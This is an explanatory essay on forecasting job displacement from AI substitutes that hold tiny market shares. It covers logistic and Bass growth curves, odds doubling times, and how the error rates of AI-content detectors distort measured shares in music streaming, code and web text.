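# Forecasting AI displacement from very small market shares

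## What a share below one percent can and cannot say

An AI substitute is something an AI system produces that people can use in place of human work, such as a generated song, a machine translation, or AI-written software. These substitutes often have only a fraction of a percent of a market when they first appear in the statistics. A forecaster cannot tell from that share alone whether a substitute will stay at that level or go on to take work away from people, and two cases from 2026 show how much the outcomes can differ.

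Fully AI-generated tracks made up 1–3% of streams on the music service Deezer in April, according to the company's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) gave the same range for October. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a proposed set of code changes is called a pull request. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, started 17% of pull requests there in March and more than 40% in September. These figures come from EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), a summary of GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). Agents that could write a pull request unaided had hardly existed before 2025.

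The contrast is a little unfair because streams measure what people play, while pull requests measure what agents produce. Uploads are the closer equivalent on Deezer, and AI music made up 44% of new tracks there in April, which is much more like the pattern for AI code.

### Two readings of a tiny number

Most people treat a share below one percent as negligible. Oliver Schusser, who heads Apple Music, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks reaching the service were entirely AI-made and that they drew less than 0.5% of listening. RouteNote quotes him calling the usage "really tiny". AppleInsider's headline was *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*, and Music 3.0's *Apple Music Has Good And Bad News About AI Music* even doubted that Apple needed to act at all.

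One play in two hundred is very little, so this is a fair description of April 2026. It works as a forecast only if whatever keeps listeners away now continues to do so, and the platforms don't seem sure that it will. Deezer credits the low figure to its own measures, which include dropping AI tracks from recommendations. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) describes the platforms as betting that the low listening may not last. If a company's policy is holding a share down, a forecaster who treats that share as a measure of listeners' taste is misreading it.

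The opposite reading is that such a small share is alarming. The best-known example is an argument by Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, about the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. In a published talk, Kurzweil (2007) recalled sceptics who pointed out, seven and a half years into the fifteen-year project, that researchers had finished only 1% of it. He replied that "if you double one percent seven more times you get 100 percent", and that this is what happened. The arithmetic is right, since seven doublings multiply a quantity by 128. Kurzweil (2005) made the same argument with lily pads in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake when the owner decides it is safe to go on holiday, and he returns a few weeks later to find the fish dead.

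Kurzweil could also cite a forecast he made this way. In the mid-1980s the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had about 10,000 connected machines and was doubling every year. Ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand, so he expected a worldwide network of tens of millions of machines by 1995 or 1996. By his account, it arrived about two years earlier than he had predicted.

### What the genome argument rests on

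The claim that the Human Genome Project was 1% complete at its halfway point is shaky, though the lesson drawn from it holds. In September 1998, a little past halfway, the US National Human Genome Research Institute wrote in its plan for the remaining years that laboratories had completed about 6% of the sequence (NHGRI 1998). Four doublings from 6% would nearly finish it. Even if the halfway point came a full year before the plan, and the completed share doubled in that year, the halfway figure would be nearer 3% than 1%. The project still went from a few percent to completion in April 2003, the date given in the US Department of Energy's *Research Goals*, so a straight-line projection from the early years would have been badly wrong.

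The trouble is that those last doublings depended on a fixed, known total, which the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Passes Midpoint* (1998) gave as all 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of human DNA. A sequenced base stayed sequenced, so the finished fraction could only rise. The doublings also depended on funders, who had undertaken to pay until the end. NHGRI called its own target "highly ambitious, even audacious", and wrote that sequencing capacity would have to grow two to three times and that the project would need continued support from the administration and Congress. Even then, "100%" needed a definition, and NHGRI's left out the highly repetitive stretches that the technology of the day could not handle.

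Nobody has promised to bring AI music to 100% of listening, listeners who try it can go back, and the company that runs the platform may be working against it. The example of lily pads spreading across a lake leaves out this kind of opposition, because nothing in the lake eats the pads.

Kurzweil said in the 2007 talk that any single development is unpredictable, and that only the overall effect of these technologies is predictable. He unintentionally gave an example when he praised Torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug that had done very well in mid-stage trials. According to a footnote in the transcript, Pfizer had stopped developing it in 2006, after too many patients in the final-stage trials died. The AI share of streams on one music service is a single development in this sense. Kurzweil's smooth curves also describe amounts of information, such as bases sequenced or machines connected,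 whereas a market share depends on what other sellers and customers do.

Kurzweil's examples also have a selection problem. According to *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, an online critique of the book, he omits many technologies that have broken his law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil did warn against applying exponential growth too aggressively, citing stock prices during the internet bubble. But that warning concerns the pace of growth, not how often a technology with a 1% share fails to grow further.

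A quantity that grows exponentially looks insignificant for most of its history, so a small market share is poor evidence that a large one is far off. This does not show that the share will ever become large.

### Shares, curves and odds

A *share* is the AI substitute's part of a stated total in a stated period, such as 0.5% of listening on Apple Music in April 2026. *Displacement* is the fall in human work or income that the substitute causes. Either can rise without the other. A café owner who starts playing generated music in a previously silent café adds to the share without taking work or income from any musician. If an advertising agency generates a jingle that it would once have hired a composer to write, the composer loses a commission, but no streaming service records that loss.

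Forecasters commonly describe the growth of a share with a *logistic curve*, also called an S-curve. It rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off. Its formula is

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

where s(t) is the share at time t and k sets the speed of growth. L is the *ceiling*, the share at which the curve levels off. The time t0 is the *inflection point*, the moment of fastest growth, when the share stands at exactly half the ceiling. At any moment the share grows at a rate of k × s × (1 - s/L). The last factor is the room still left under the ceiling, and it shrinks as the share fills that room.

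Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to s(t) ≈ L × e^(k(t - t0)). This is exponential growth, and Kurzweil's doublings describe only this part of the curve. A forecaster cannot determine the ceiling L from this part, because L and t0 appear only in the combined constant L × e^(-k × t0).

Doubling the share itself makes a bad yardstick, because a share of 60% cannot double. The *odds* avoid this. They are the share divided by one minus the share, so a share of 0.5% has odds of 0.005/0.995, or 1 to 199, and a share of 50% has odds of 1 to 1. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the ceiling is 100%, the logistic formula rearranges to

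ln( s / (1 - s) ) = k(t - t0)

which is a straight line in time with slope k. The odds then double at regular intervals of ln 2 / k, about 0.693/k, and this interval is the *odds doubling time*. While a share is small, its odds and the share itself are almost the same number, so at the start little hangs on the choice.

Suppose a substitute has 0.5% of a market and its ceiling is 100%. Its log-odds are ln(1/199), or -5.29, and at half the market they would be ln(1), or 0. Each doubling of the odds adds 0.693 to the log-odds, so reaching half the market takes 5.29/0.693, or 7.6, doublings. That is 3.8 years if the odds double every six months, or 7.6 years if they double once a year.

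| Doublings of the odds | Share | Years, doubling every six months | Years, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 7.4% | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 24.3% | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 56.3% | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 83.7% | 5 | 10 |

On the faster schedule, the substitute still holds only 7% after two years, when many observers would still call it a niche, but it has a majority two years later. The table also shows that seven doublings of the odds take a share from 1% to about 56%, not the 100% in Kurzweil's remark about the genome. He reached 100% by doubling the finished fraction itself, with no slowing near the end. That may suit a sequencing project with a deadline, but it suits a market badly because the last customers are usually the hardest to win.

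The ceiling L, the share at which growth levels off, matters more than any of this. With the same early growth, a curve that levels off at 60% takes 9.2 doubling times to go from 0.5% to 50%, because it is already flattening as it nears 50%. A curve that levels off at 40% never reaches 50%. The figure of 7.6 doubling times therefore rests on the most favourable assumption, a ceiling of 100%. The two readings of a tiny share differ in what they assume about L and the growth rate k, and neither can be determined from the share alone.

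### From a small share to a forecast

Forecasting from a small share starts with checking what total the figure refers to, who counted it, and how large the error might be. Small errors in small numbers can shift a forecast substantially. Music 3.0 misprinted Apple's "below 0.5%" as ".05%", and a forecaster who copied the error would have placed AI music 3.3 doublings further from half the market, which is more than a year and a half of growth even on the fast schedule.

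The next step is to estimate growth, which requires at least two measurements of the same thing. Public figures often don't provide them. Schusser gave a figure of "below 0.5%" in April 2026, and an open letter from Apple Music in May put AI music at "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*. Both figures are upper bounds, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Deezer's figure was 1–3% in both April and October, so the actual share could have stayed the same or almost tripled.

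Once forecasters have even a rough growth rate, they look to history for a *base rate*, which is how often comparable substitutes that reached a given share went on to reach a given larger one. The genome story can't provide a base rate, since it is a single case that people remember because it succeeded. Forecasters then have to estimate the ceiling from causes, such as the substitute's cost, its quality, and who allows or blocks it, because the early part of the curve holds so little information about the ceiling.

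Estimating lost work from the share is worthwhile only after that, and it requires separate evidence on prices, total demand, and what users of the substitute would otherwise have bought.

Last, the forecaster states a probability for an event defined clearly enough that two people who disagree could later agree on who was right. "AI music will take over" is too vague, so the forecaster could instead use "Fully AI-generated tracks will make up at least 10% of streams on Deezer, by Deezer's own count, in some month before the end of 2029." Starting from 2%, the middle of Deezer's range, reaching 10% takes about two and a half doublings of the odds, so an odds doubling time of fifteen months or less would be enough if growth doesn't stall first.

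## Checking what the figure counts and how wrong it may be

Before fitting a curve to a market share, a forecaster has to know what it is a share of. The figure can vary widely depending on what is counted, as an invented example shows. A website sells stock images to magazines and advertisers. In one month its sellers upload 100,000 new images, of which AI generated 24,000 outright and people made another 16,000 with AI doing part of the work. The whole catalogue holds 5 million images, and 150,000 of them are fully generated. Customers download 2 million images that month and pay $2 each on average. Fully generated images make up 20,000 of those downloads and sell for 60 cents each.

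| What the share counts | AI part | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uploads, any use of AI | 40,000 | 100,000 | 40% |
| New uploads, fully generated | 24,000 | 100,000 | 24% |
| Whole catalogue, fully generated | 150,000 | 5,000,000 | 3% |
| Downloads, fully generated | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 1% |
| Spending, fully generated | $12,000 | $4,000,000 | 0.3% |

Every row is an accurate figure for the same site in the same month, yet the odds in the top and bottom rows differ by almost eight doublings. If the odds double every six months, mistaking one row for the other makes a forecast wrong by nearly four years, before any modelling error is added.

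### What the total contains

Uploads measure supply and downloads measure use. Supply is much easier to inflate, because uploading an image that nobody wants costs the seller almost nothing. Spending is the closest measure of what human artists stand to lose.

AI's share of the catalogue lags behind its share of new uploads because the catalogue also includes images from earlier years. Suppose fully generated images stay at 24% of uploads for another year. They add 288,000 images to a catalogue that grows to 6.2 million, and their share of the catalogue rises from 3% to 7%. Someone watching only the catalogue would see AI's share more than double, even though its share of new uploads had not changed.

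Real data show the same split. Pew Research Center (2026) examined webpages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that about 10% of a random sample from July 2026 showed strong signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Pew put the figure at 35%.

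The line between generated and assisted work is harder to draw. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, though the lightest edits in one of its test sets changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, which sells a widely used AI-text detector, labels text "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. Both rules are valid, but a share measured under one can't extend a series measured under the other.

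The cut-off for flagging a page as AI text can matter as much as the definition of AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, using the same free Pangram model as Pew on pages from the same archive. The difference in languages covered doesn't explain why this is higher than Pew's figure, because Pew covered only English and the paper's English-only figure was higher still, at 33%. The more likely explanation is how each team used the model. On pages from before 2022, which people almost certainly wrote, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages for Visokay and colleagues and about 1% or less for Pew, which suggests that Pew set a stricter cut-off. Visokay and colleagues also added an allowance for AI pages that the model misses.

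### Who counts, and what they control

Deezer's figure of 1–3% of streams includes fraudulent plays that it removes from royalties, and Deezer can influence the figure through the tracks it recommends. It can also change AI's share of its catalogue. In its July press release, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer announced that it would remove AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months, which will reduce that share even if listening habits stay the same. The 50% in the title describes peak days in June, so comparing it with April's 44% may mean comparing a peak with an average.

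Deezer also licenses its detector to other music companies, so it has a commercial reason to present the tool as accurate. That is a reason to look for independent tests, though it isn't evidence that Deezer's numbers are wrong.

Estimates of AI agents' share of code depend on who counts and how. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found an AI agent's mark on 21% of the 1,805 most recent public pull requests it sampled, the latest from the end of October. Across the 32 programming languages it tracks, the share for the whole of October was 30.1%. GitHub's own figure for September was above 40%. Plotting these three figures as one series could show growth, decline or both, depending on their order.

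### Three ways of spotting AI output

Most published shares rest on a detector, a program that classifies items one at a time as made by AI or by humans. Its *sensitivity* is the fraction of AI items it catches, and its *false-positive rate* is the fraction of human items it wrongly marks as AI. Missed AI items lower the measured share and false positives raise it, so the net error depends on the true share. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the two errors cancel when AI makes up about 9% of the total. Below that level the measured share is too high, because there are so many human items to misclassify, and above it the measured share is too low.

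A second method counts declared signatures, such as the line a coding agent adds to its work to say it took part. This method undercounts. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents this way, calls each of its counts a minimum because it sees only public code, some agents work under the programmer's own name, and GitHub users often squash many small changes into one, which removes the signature. Its totals for agents that declare themselves are also estimates, and Amplifying warns in its *Coding Agents Index* (2026) that large totals can vary by 30 to 40% between runs.

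The third method estimates the share of AI writing in a whole collection of documents, without classifying each one. The Alpha estimator, which Liang and colleagues published in 2024, finds the mixture of human and AI writing that best explains the adjectives in the collection. It can overestimate the AI share. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran it on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. It attributed 13.1% of the review papers and 1.9% of the others to AI, while Pangram attributed none. Review papers may use more of the adjectives that chatbots favour.

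Elazar and Antoniak corrected for these false alarms, but the two methods still gave different growth rates. By the corrected word counts, the AI share of review papers rose from 12.9% in 2023 to 28.2% in 2025, an odds doubling time of 17 months. By Pangram's labels, it rose from 7.4% to 43.3%, a doubling time of about seven months. A forecaster who had only one of these series could not tell from it that the growth rate depends so much on the method.

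### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

If the two error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share. Flagged items consist of the AI items that the detector catches and the human items that it wrongly marks:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 - true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share - false-positive rate) / (sensitivity - false-positive rate)

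This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its properties. The paper uses specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

In a market of 100,000 items with a true AI share of 0.5%, AI made 500 items and people made 99,500. A detector with a sensitivity of 99.8% would catch 499 of the 500 AI items.

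| False-positive rate | Human items wrongly flagged | All items flagged | Observed share | Human part of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 995 | 1,494 | 1.49% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 599 | 0.60% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 509 | 0.51% | 2% |

If 0.5% of items are AI work, a detector that catches 99.8% of them and has a 1% false-positive rate will flag 1.494% of all items, about three times the true share. Two out of three flagged items are then human work. If the forecaster knows the false-positive rate exactly, the formula recovers the true share: (0.01494 - 0.01) / (0.998 - 0.01), or 0.5%.

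The corrected estimate is very fragile if the forecaster does not know the detector's false-positive rate. If the true share is 0.5% and the false-positive rate is 1%, a forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.5% gets a share of 1.0%, twice the right answer. One who assumes 1.5% gets a share slightly below zero. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible result like this means the assumed error rates cannot be right for the data. Sensitivity matters much less when the share is this small. If the detector caught only 90% of AI items and the forecaster still assumed 99.8%, the estimate would drop only from 0.50% to about 0.45%.

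An uncorrected false-positive rate also makes growth look slower than it is. If the true share doubles from 0.5% to 1%, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate shows a rise from 1.49% to 1.99%, an increase of only a third. An odds doubling time computed from those raw figures would be about 2.4 times the true one.

Apple Music's statement that AI draws less than 0.5% of listening gives an upper bound. False positives could only have raised the measured share, so they can't make the bound too low, but missed tracks can. If Apple's method caught only half of AI listening, the true share could be almost 1%.

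The error rates are estimated from tests, so they can be wrong too. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test came back positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. Their correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the false-positive rate came from only 32 people known not to have HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure itself.

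A detector can produce no false positives in a small test and still have a false-positive rate larger than the market share being measured. If it wrongly flags a fraction f of human items, the chance that it clears n of them in a row is (1 - f)^n, which falls to about 5% when f is 3/n. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero cleared all 200 human texts in a small check. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%, which in a market with no AI would produce an apparent AI share three times as large as an observed share of 0.5%.

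### Whether the error rates carry over

The correction assumes that the detector makes mistakes as often on the market in question as it did in the test. Visokay and colleagues checked this assumption. They set the free Pangram model to wrongly flag 1% of English human text in a standard test set, then ran it on 30 archived snapshots of the web from 2019 to 2021. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which is consistent with the model reacting to site templates.

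Some of those old pages might have contained early machine writing, so the team ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the free model had flagged. The free model was therefore almost certainly wrong about those 1,593. If the team had used the laboratory rate of 1% and the sensitivity of about 72% that they measured on English AI text, they would have estimated that AI wrote 38% of bilingual pages from before ChatGPT existed.

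They measured false-positive rates on the old pages, separately by language, page length and type of website. They had to estimate sensitivity from collections of known AI text, and they excluded any collection the detector had trained on. Including those collections would have raised the apparent sensitivity on English text from about 72% to 90% and lowered the estimated AI share by roughly a fifth.

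### How accurate the detectors are

Deezer says its detector is 99.8% accurate, and that it may miss about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. The company labels whole albums to reduce errors further. At those error rates, which are in the bottom row of the table above, detector error would barely change a share of 1–3%. However, the rates are per track and the share is measured in streams, so a single wrongly flagged hit would distort the share more than thousands of wrongly flagged songs that hardly anyone plays.

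Independent tests of music detectors are less reassuring. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on 10-second excerpts from a collection of human songs and the output of ten music generators. One detector, published by Deezer, looks for regular peaks that AI generators leave in the sound spectrum. It did well on generators it had trained on, missing 2.8% of AI tracks and wrongly flagging 2.0% of human ones.

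Liu and colleagues then removed one generator at a time from the training data and tested the detectors on songs from that generator. Deezer's method caught 98% of the songs from Suno, but it missed 61% from Udio and 97% from Google's Lyria. Slightly changing the pitch and speed of AI tracks made it miss 94% of them. The team trained its own version of the published method, and the system Deezer uses may do much better. The company says it has made significant progress in detecting songs from generators it has no training data for.

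Some of the other detectors did worse on unfamiliar human music. One neural network looked like the best of the group because it made almost no mistakes in the ordinary test and missed less than 1% of the tracks from any generator held out of its training. But it labelled 72% of 8,672 human recordings uploaded before 2010 as AI. Deezer's method wrongly flagged 5.6% of the same recordings. If AI's true market share were 0.5%, that rate would produce an observed share of about 6%, so a detector's performance on unfamiliar human music matters more to a forecaster than its score on AI songs. The two commercial services in the comparison, Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI, wrongly flagged 9% and 71% of human tracks.

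The best commercial text detectors have done better. Desai and colleagues tested two systems on 9,687 human documents in English. Pangram 4.1 flagged none, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. By the 3/n rule, Pangram's false-positive rate is at most roughly 0.03%, low enough for measuring a share of half a percent. One of the authors works for Pangram. The team had also removed messy documents, such as machine-translated spam, and everything not in English, both of which a count of the real web has to handle.

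Error rates depend heavily on the detector. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found almost no errors with Pangram, while open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. The best tools also charge by the word, so Visokay and colleagues scored their 5 million pages with free ones and ran the commercial detector only on samples.

Detectors catch less AI text when it comes from a new model or is deliberately disguised. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a plain prompt, the detectors caught at least 99% of the passages. When Epoch gave the models five samples of an author's writing to imitate, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%. Imitated scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's passages in that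 style. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), detectors trained on text from OpenAI's other models generally struggled with GPT-5. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes one classifier that caught text from Gemini and DeepSeek but failed on GPT-5.2, and another that struggled with Gemini.

### Growth that is not there

A series of shares can rise because the measuring tool changed. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) provides data for estimating how large this effect could be. Researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. With "mixed" verdicts counted as AI, GPTZero flagged 392 of the first group and 10 of the second.

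Suppose a data provider reports an AI share of 0.5% using Pangram and then switches to GPTZero. At those rates, GPTZero would flag 78.4% of that 0.5% and 2% of everything else, so the published share would jump to 2.4%. The switch alone would account for more than two doublings of the odds. The size of the jump is rough because the 2% is based on only ten articles. In a market with a large AI share, the published share would fall instead, because the 21.6% of Pangram's flags that GPTZero did not flag would outweigh GPTZero's extra flags.

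Changing the labelling rule can do the same with a single detector. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's plain "AI" label was wrongly applied to very few essays written before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" essays as well, and accepting lower-confidence verdicts, raised the false-positive rate tenfold.

A count based on declared signatures can jump when a company starts or stops signing its agent's work. According to Amplifying, the code editor Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026, then signed about a million commits, or saved changes, a month through the spring. Any chart of agents' share based on signatures over that period therefore includes a jump that reflects Cursor's attribution settings. The reverse happened in November 2025, when the signal Amplifying used to find work by OpenAI's Codex disappeared and Codex briefly looked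 absent.

Slow changes are harder to see. Between 2019 and 2026 the share of long pages in the web archive rose from 49% to 54%, and the share of short ones fell. Detectors work worst on short texts, so Visokay and colleagues warn that this drift would make a detector catch more AI over time even if the AI share stayed constant. New generators can instead hide growth. If a detector misses a popular new music generator, the AI share will seem to stall, then jump when the detector's maker retrains it.

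If last year's items were kept, forecasters can rescore them with this year's detector to see how much of the rise comes from the change in detector. If not, they can run both versions side by side for a few months to calculate a factor for joining the two series. Epoch AI notes that companies can update their detectors without notice, so it helps to record the version next to each figure.

A second test uses items that nobody could have made with AI. The flagged share among them estimates the false-positive rate and should stay flat from one period to the next. Pew Research Center's data happen to include such a baseline. Pew reports that its detector flagged 0.41% of pages on US government (.gov) sites in the first half of 2021, so an observed share has to rise well above that before it is evidence of AI use. The share for government sites was nearly twice as high in early 2026, at 0.76%,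 but that was only about five of 669 pages. Half a year earlier it was 1.4%, or about seven of 509 pages.

A simple way to correct for drift in the mix of items is to compute the share separately for short and long pages, or for each language or genre, and then combine the results with fixed weights. A second detector also helps, provided it fails for different reasons. Visokay and colleagues found that their two detectors both flagged 5,278 old human-written pages, compared with the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Pangram's commercial detector was a poor complement to the free one because the two tended to miss the same AI texts. Tracking sensitivity requires testing the detector on fresh output from the newest generators every few months.

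Nobody has a good way to measure a detector's false-positive rate on human work made today. Researchers can use archived pages to measure how often it flags writing from 2019, but they can't collect a large sample of the current web and be sure that people wrote it. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, but they could not tell whether those were false alarms or AI articles that Pangram had missed. If a substitute's measured market share is only 0.5%, false alarms at that rate could account for all of it.

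## Fitting a growth curve to early data

Two readings of a share are enough for a first estimate of its growth, as long as both count the same thing in the same way. The forecaster converts each share to log-odds and subtracts the earlier figure from the later one. Then

odds doubling time = 0.693 × time between readings / rise in log-odds

As a simple example, GitHub reported that AI agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The log-odds of 17% are ln(0.17/0.83), or -1.59, and those of 40% are ln(0.4/0.6), or -0.41. The log-odds rose by 1.18 in six months, so the odds doubled about every three and a half months, or faster, since 40% is a lower bound. The same calculation on the share itself gives a doubling time of almost five months.

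With three or more readings, the forecaster plots the log-odds against time and fits a straight line, as *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) does for power generation. If the points curve downwards, either growth is slowing for some outside reason or the ceiling is well below 100%.

### How error widens the range

Suppose AI made 20 of the 10,000 items sampled from a market, or 0.2%, and 40 of another 10,000 sampled six months later. The odds seem to have doubled, but the counts are so small that chance alone could have produced much of the rise. When a share is tiny, the standard error of its log-odds is about 1/√(number of AI items found), so a larger sample reduces the error only because it contains more AI items.

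| Sample size | First reading | Six months later | Estimated odds doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% (20 items) | 0.4% (40 items) | 6 months | 3.4 to 26 months |
| 100,000 | 0.2% (200 items) | 0.4% (400 items) | 6 months | 4.8 to 7.9 months |
| 10,000 | 20% (2,000 items) | 33.3% (3,333 items) | 6 months | 5.5 to 6.6 months |

The range in the top row is too wide for most purposes. Even with a ceiling of 100%, going from 0.4% to half the market would take a little over two years at the fast end and more than 17 years at the slow end.

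A larger sample doesn't correct an error in the detector. Suppose a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.2% of items and, six months later, 1.4%. After correction, the true shares are 0.2% and 0.4%, so the doubling time is six months. If the false-positive rate is really 0.9%, the doubling time is about eight months, and if it is 1.1%, less than four. Rounding creates similar uncertainty. A published "0.2%" could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, and a published "0.4%" from 0.35% to 0.45%, so over the same six months the doubling time could be anywhere from just under four months to just over a year.

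The easiest way to reduce the error in the growth rate k is usually to wait longer between readings. The error in k is the error in the change in log-odds divided by the time between readings, so doubling that time halves the error, whereas halving it through sampling takes four times as many items. Waiting works only if k stays constant over that time.

### Why early readings leave the ceiling open

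Long before its inflection point t0, a logistic curve with ceiling L and growth rate k is almost a pure exponential:

s(t) ≈ L × e^(-k × t0) × e^(kt)

Call the constant part A, so that A = L × e^(-k × t0). Early readings determine k, from the slope, and A, from the height. They don't determine L, because any ceiling fits as long as the inflection point moves with it:

t0 = ln(L/A) / k

If the forecaster doubles the ceiling L, the midpoint t0 moves later by ln 2 / k, which is one doubling time, and the early part of the curve barely changes. A substitute that will level off at 10% of a market and one that will level off at 80% can have nearly the same market share throughout the first year, with the larger one reaching its midpoint three doubling times later.

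The exponential approximation loses a little information about the ceiling. A logistic share s with ceiling L grows at the relative rate k × (1 - s/L), so at a share of 0.5% it grows at 99.5% of k if the ceiling is 100%, and at 90% of k if the ceiling is 5%. A forecaster who already knew k could use that difference to estimate the ceiling. But k has to be estimated from the same data, and a slightly higher k offsets the effect of a lower ceiling. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an online essay, describes the task as telling apart two exponentials with almost the same exponent at the start of their ranges.

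The table shows two curves that both start at 0.1%. One has a ceiling of 90% and doubles about once per period at first. The other has a ceiling of 5% and a k that is 7% higher.

| Period | Ceiling 90% | Ceiling 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 1 | 0.200% | 0.205% |
| 2 | 0.399% | 0.412% |
| 3 | 0.794% | 0.794% |
| 4 | 1.57% | 1.42% |
| 5 | 3.09% | 2.27% |
| 6 | 5.98% | 3.18% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 4.4% |
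| 10 | 47.9% | 4.9% |

Over the first three periods the curves differ by at most about 4%. Detecting the gap at period 2 would take about 3,100 AI items, even if the forecaster already knew one of the curves exactly. At a share of 0.4%, that means checking nearly 800,000 items. At period 4, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 157 AI items on one curve and 142 on the other, which is still too close to tell them apart. At period 5 the counts would be 309 and 227, a clear difference, but by then the lower curve has reached 45% of its ceiling.

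All of this assumes that the true curve is logistic, with growth slowing in proportion to the part of the ceiling already filled. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) instead consider a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and slows only afterwards. Readings from before the halfway point are then the same for every ceiling, so even infinitely many noise-free readings would give no information about the ceiling.

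In one simulated contagion, 10% of the population differs from the other 90% in immunity and incubation time. Two versions with very different settings for these groups produce the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge strongly. Markets can behave the same way. The first figures for an AI substitute come from the people who tried it first, and if they differ from the customers who might come later, the figures contain no information about those later customers.

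### The Bass model

Marketing researchers often use a relative of the logistic curve that Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of durable goods. It counts people who adopt a product for the first time. Bunea, Della Posta and colleagues (2019), in *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?*, set it out with three parameters. The market size m is the number of people who will ever adopt, so it plays the part of the ceiling. The coefficient of innovation, usually written p, covers people who adopt because of advertising or news. The coefficient of imitation, q, covers people who copy earlier adopters. If Y people have adopted so far, the growth in each period is

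new adopters = (p + q × Y/m) × (m - Y)

With p at zero, this is the logistic curve. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the Bass model has the same weakness:

new adopters = p × m + (q - p) × Y - q × Y²/m

While Y is tiny compared with m, the last term is too small to detect. Early sales then determine only the product p × m and the difference q - p, which isn't enough to estimate m separately. Bunea and colleagues could estimate m directly in only a few of the 26 national solar markets they studied, so they set it using the nearest official target for solar capacity.

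The model also assumes that nobody goes back. This suits solar panels, which people rarely take off the roof, better than it suits songs.

The Bass model's extra parameter, p, may not be needed. Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026), in *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, fitted Bass and logistic curves to home solar installations in Catalonia from June 2016 to May 2024. The Bass fit put p at zero, and the logistic curve fitted equally well with one fewer parameter. The logistic fit put the inflection point in January 2023 and the ceiling at 118,600 installations, when 102,858 residential systems were already in place. Callau-Boix and colleagues say a good estimate is possible only with data from after the peak in growth, which they had.

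The growth rate also depended on the choice of curve. A pure exponential fitted up to June 2023 gave 0.955 a year, a doubling time of almost nine months. The logistic fit gave 1.46 a year, a doubling time of under six months, because in a logistic curve the later slowdown is an effect of the ceiling. Growth estimates are therefore most reliable while no slowdown is visible, but the ceiling is hardest to estimate then.

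### How far off fitted ceilings are

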